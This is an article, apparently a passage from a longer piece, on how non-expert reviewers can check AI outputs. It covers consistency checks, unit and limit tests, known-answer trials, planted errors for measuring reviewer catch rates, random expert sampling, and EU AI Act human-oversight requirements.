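In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant suspects bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail but then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A reviewer needs no legal training to see that this is inconsistent. However, a model that refused bail to everyone would pass this check.

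GPT-4's forecasts often contradicted each other too. For 10.9% of questions, the probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Instructing it to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that more consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks. But adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not make the forecasts more accurate. Like fluent prose, consistency therefore stops being a useful sign of quality when someone produces it directly.

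A newer model gives a similar result. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started with contradictory forecasts from GPT-5.1 and measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but reduced the error by only 2.8%. Having a language model without special training reconcile them also removed every contradiction but increased the error by 4.0%. The most accurate method, a model trained to read the reasoning behind the forecasts, reduced the error by 9.3% but left some contradictions.

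The easiest consistency check is to ask the same question again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked small and medium-sized models each question 15 more times. Errors that varied between attempts became much rarer in larger models, but errors repeated every time did not. Asking a different model is more likely to expose a repeated error. When one model always gave the same wrong answer, a second model from another company consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of those questions. These models are old, and if models' mistakes are becoming more alike, a second model will now help less.

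A failed consistency check proves an error only if the answers must agree. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used looser checks, which correct answers can fail, and when its researchers inspected 967 apparent failures by hand, only 62% were real faults. A false alarm might be a model calling David Bowie the singer of "Space Oddity" in one answer and its author in another, when both are true.

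### Four formulas for a pulley

Suppose two weights, m₁ and m₂, hang from the ends of a rope over a frictionless pulley. A reviewer who cannot work out how fast m₁ accelerates downwards can still test a proposed formula. The result must have units of acceleration. It must be zero if the weights are equal, and g, the acceleration of a freely falling object, if m₂ is zero. Swapping the weights must reverse the direction of the acceleration without changing its size.

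| Formula | Units | Equal weights | m₂ is zero | Weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), correct | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| g(m₁ − m₂) | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| g(m₁ − m₂)/m₁ | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²) | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The last formula is wrong. If m₁ is 3 kg and m₂ is 1 kg, it gives 0.8g, but the correct acceleration is 0.5g.

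Conservation of energy exposes the mistake. When the heavier weight has fallen a distance h, the two weights together have lost 2gh of gravitational energy. At an acceleration of 0.8g, they would have gained 3.2gh of energy of motion, which is 1.2gh more than they lost. This test is much stronger, but stronger checks often come closer to redoing the work, and anyone who can carry out this one could use the same equation to derive the right formula.

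*CMPhysBench* (2025), a set of physics problems for testing AI models, recommends that developers build checks of units, limits and conservation laws into their systems. If they do, most answers that reach a reviewer will already have passed these checks, so repeating the checks will catch few errors.

### Known answers, real sources and the right question

A reviewer needs only an answer key to test a system on problems with known answers. If the system solves 50 out of 50, its error rate on problems of that kind is probably below 6%, because a system with a higher rate would make at least one mistake in 50 problems more than 95% of the time.

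The trial is misleading if the system has already seen the answers. Paleka and colleagues warn that past questions are a doubtful test of a forecaster when nobody knows what was in its training data. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by testing models on questions published after the models' release. The problems must also resemble the work the system will do, and sometimes no suitable ones exist. Before 2020, for example, there were few past questions for testing a pandemic forecaster.

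Looking up references takes no expertise either. If a source doesn't exist, the claim loses the evidence offered for it and the reviewer has a reason to distrust the other references, though the claim may still be true. If the source exists, the reviewer can ask which sentence supports the claim and search the source for it. They may still be unable to judge whether the study behind that sentence was any good.

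Reviewers know what they need, so they can check whether an output answers their question. If a charity asks how many deaths a vaccine programme would prevent and the report estimates infections prevented instead, the charity's director can reject the report without knowing any epidemiology. It helps to write down the quantity, place and period they need before reading the output, because a fluent answer to a slightly different question can make the difference easy to forget.

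This check may be more useful for strong systems than for weak ones. According to *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), stronger models usually apply the right physics. When they fail, they may miscalculate, give a familiar textbook result that does not fit the question, or calculate a different quantity from the one requested. A textbook result will have sensible units and limits, so checking those would not expose the mistake.

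A reviewer can check whether an answer serves their purpose only if they understand what it claims. It took mathematicians to see that most of Aletheia's technically correct solutions to Erdős problems addressed the wrong problem, and reading a formal statement in Lean also takes expertise.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

Planted errors can also help an organisation estimate how many real errors its reviewers have missed. Gerald Weinberg described this method for programmers in 1970, borrowing it from an air defence system that used it to keep radar operators alert.

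Suppose someone plants 40 errors and the reviewer catches 12 of them, a catch rate of 30%. The reviewer also finds 6 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 real errors, and about 14 remain.

Forty planted errors are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. A reviewer who caught 12 of 40 could plausibly have a true catch rate from 18% to 45%. The estimated total would be 33 at the lower rate and 13 at the higher.

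| Catch rate for real errors | Estimated total | Still there |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 13 | 7 |
| 30% | 20 | 14 |
| 18% | 33 | 27 |
| 15% | 40 | 34 |

Even this range is too narrow, because finding six real errors was partly luck. With 20 real errors and a catch rate of 30%, a reviewer would find fewer than five or more than seven almost half the time.

The last row shows what happens if real errors are half as easy to spot as planted ones. If there are N real errors and the reviewer catches a share r of them, they will find rN on average. Dividing by the catch rate for planted errors, c, gives an estimate of rN/c. This is too low whenever real errors are harder to spot than planted ones (r < c), and planting more errors of the same kind will not fix it.

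If the reviewer finds no real errors, the formula gives a total of zero, but some may remain. If there were eight real errors, a reviewer with a 30% catch rate would miss them all about 6% of the time.

The method also requires an expert to plant the errors, because non-experts can plant only errors they understand, which are the ones other non-experts are most likely to notice. An expert must then confirm that the unplanted errors the reviewer reports are real. If two of the six were false alarms, the estimated total would fall from 20 to about 13.

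### Experts who caught 44%

*EduPanel*, a study from July 2026, measured reviewers this way. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention that they had altered some of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

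The experts objected to 44% of the 26 usable planted errors and to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. At these rates, they would be right more often than someone who accepted every score only if fewer than about 81% of the scores were correct. One researcher decided which scores were correct, partly by consulting the AI's comments, and the experts often disagreed with each other, so some of their objections to scores marked correct may have been reasonable.

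The experts changed their own ratings in 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% when it was correct. They had rated the videos before they saw the AI's scores, so keeping their own rating was often the sensible response to a score they distrusted. But in many workplaces, an AI system's output takes effect unless the reviewer stops it. There, an organisation should count an error as caught only if the reviewer acted on it.

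The researchers discarded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so the 44% covers only errors that an attentive viewer could check. One video contained a real error of the kind they had discarded. It said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, but they copy it beforehand. All 12 experts accepted the explanation in their first ratings, and one remarked that they did not know enough to judge it. The AI judge noticed the mistake. Spotting an error in a video is a different task from spotting a wrong score, but the example shows that reviewers can catch a respectable share of planted errors and still all miss a real one.

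### Sending a random sample to experts

Experts can measure errors directly by checking a random sample of the outputs a reviewer has accepted. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose what to send will choose the outputs they already doubt, and the errors they missed are in the others.

If a share p of the accepted outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If experts check 300 outputs and find no errors, the organisation can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. If the experts catch only 70% of errors, that upper limit rises to about 1.4%. If the system is so far beyond the experts that they cannot spot its mistakes, finding no errors sets no upper limit.

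An error rate of 1% would mean 100 errors among 10,000 accepted outputs. That may be tolerable for a translation service, but not if one error could be disastrous. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains an error that costs $10 million. The average cost is $1,000 per output, yet a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of missing the error. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, experts would need to check about 30,000 outputs without finding an error.

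A sample can therefore put an upper limit on the error rate, but it is a poor guide to total harm when rare errors cause most of it. If the organisation can tell in advance which outputs could do serious harm, its experts should spend more of their time on those. For example, they might check all 200 of the dangerous outputs and a random 100 of the others. The random sample can then only show that the error rate among the others is below about 3%, but those errors do little harm.

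Experts can also check a random sample of the outputs that the reviewer rejected. Together, the two samples give a false alarm rate and a catch rate for real errors, which the organisation can compare with the results for planted errors. It has to repeat the exercise when the system changes, because the new system may make different mistakes.

### What may a signature claim?

A signature that says only "approved" could mean that the reviewer verified the result or that nothing looked odd. A reviewer without the expertise can honestly sign a narrower statement: "The report answers the question we asked, all 14 references exist, and the totals agree. I have not verified the statistical analysis." Anyone who relies on the report then knows what still needs an expert. If the organisation has tested the reviewer with planted errors, it can add the result, for example that they caught 12 of 40.

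The EU AI Act sets requirements for the people who oversee systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sifts job applications. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Most AI-written code and proofs fall outside these rules.

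The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that its overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, "correctly interpret" its output, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people with the necessary competence must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

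Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of EU product safety law. Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough; they only have to take measures that support their learning.

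It is unclear whether a plausibility check would be enough. The wording does not require overseers to be able to do the system's job, and "necessary" leaves the level of competence open. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, noted that a European technical standard on human oversight was still under development in December 2025. The 2026 regulation also calls for Commission guidelines on how to apply both articles.

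On the most natural reading, the answer depends on which errors matter. An attentive manager with no knowledge of statistics could notice and stop recruitment software that rejects every applicant over 50. But if the main danger is a small bias that shows up only in a careful analysis of thousands of applications, the same manager's approval would not be competent oversight, however conscientious they were. For remote identification, glancing at a match to see whether it looks reasonable would hardly count as separate verification.

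An organisation cannot avoid the question by adding a person who signs everything. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in its decisions. The organisation would still have to show that the signer is competent, and a measured catch rate would be better evidence than a training certificate.
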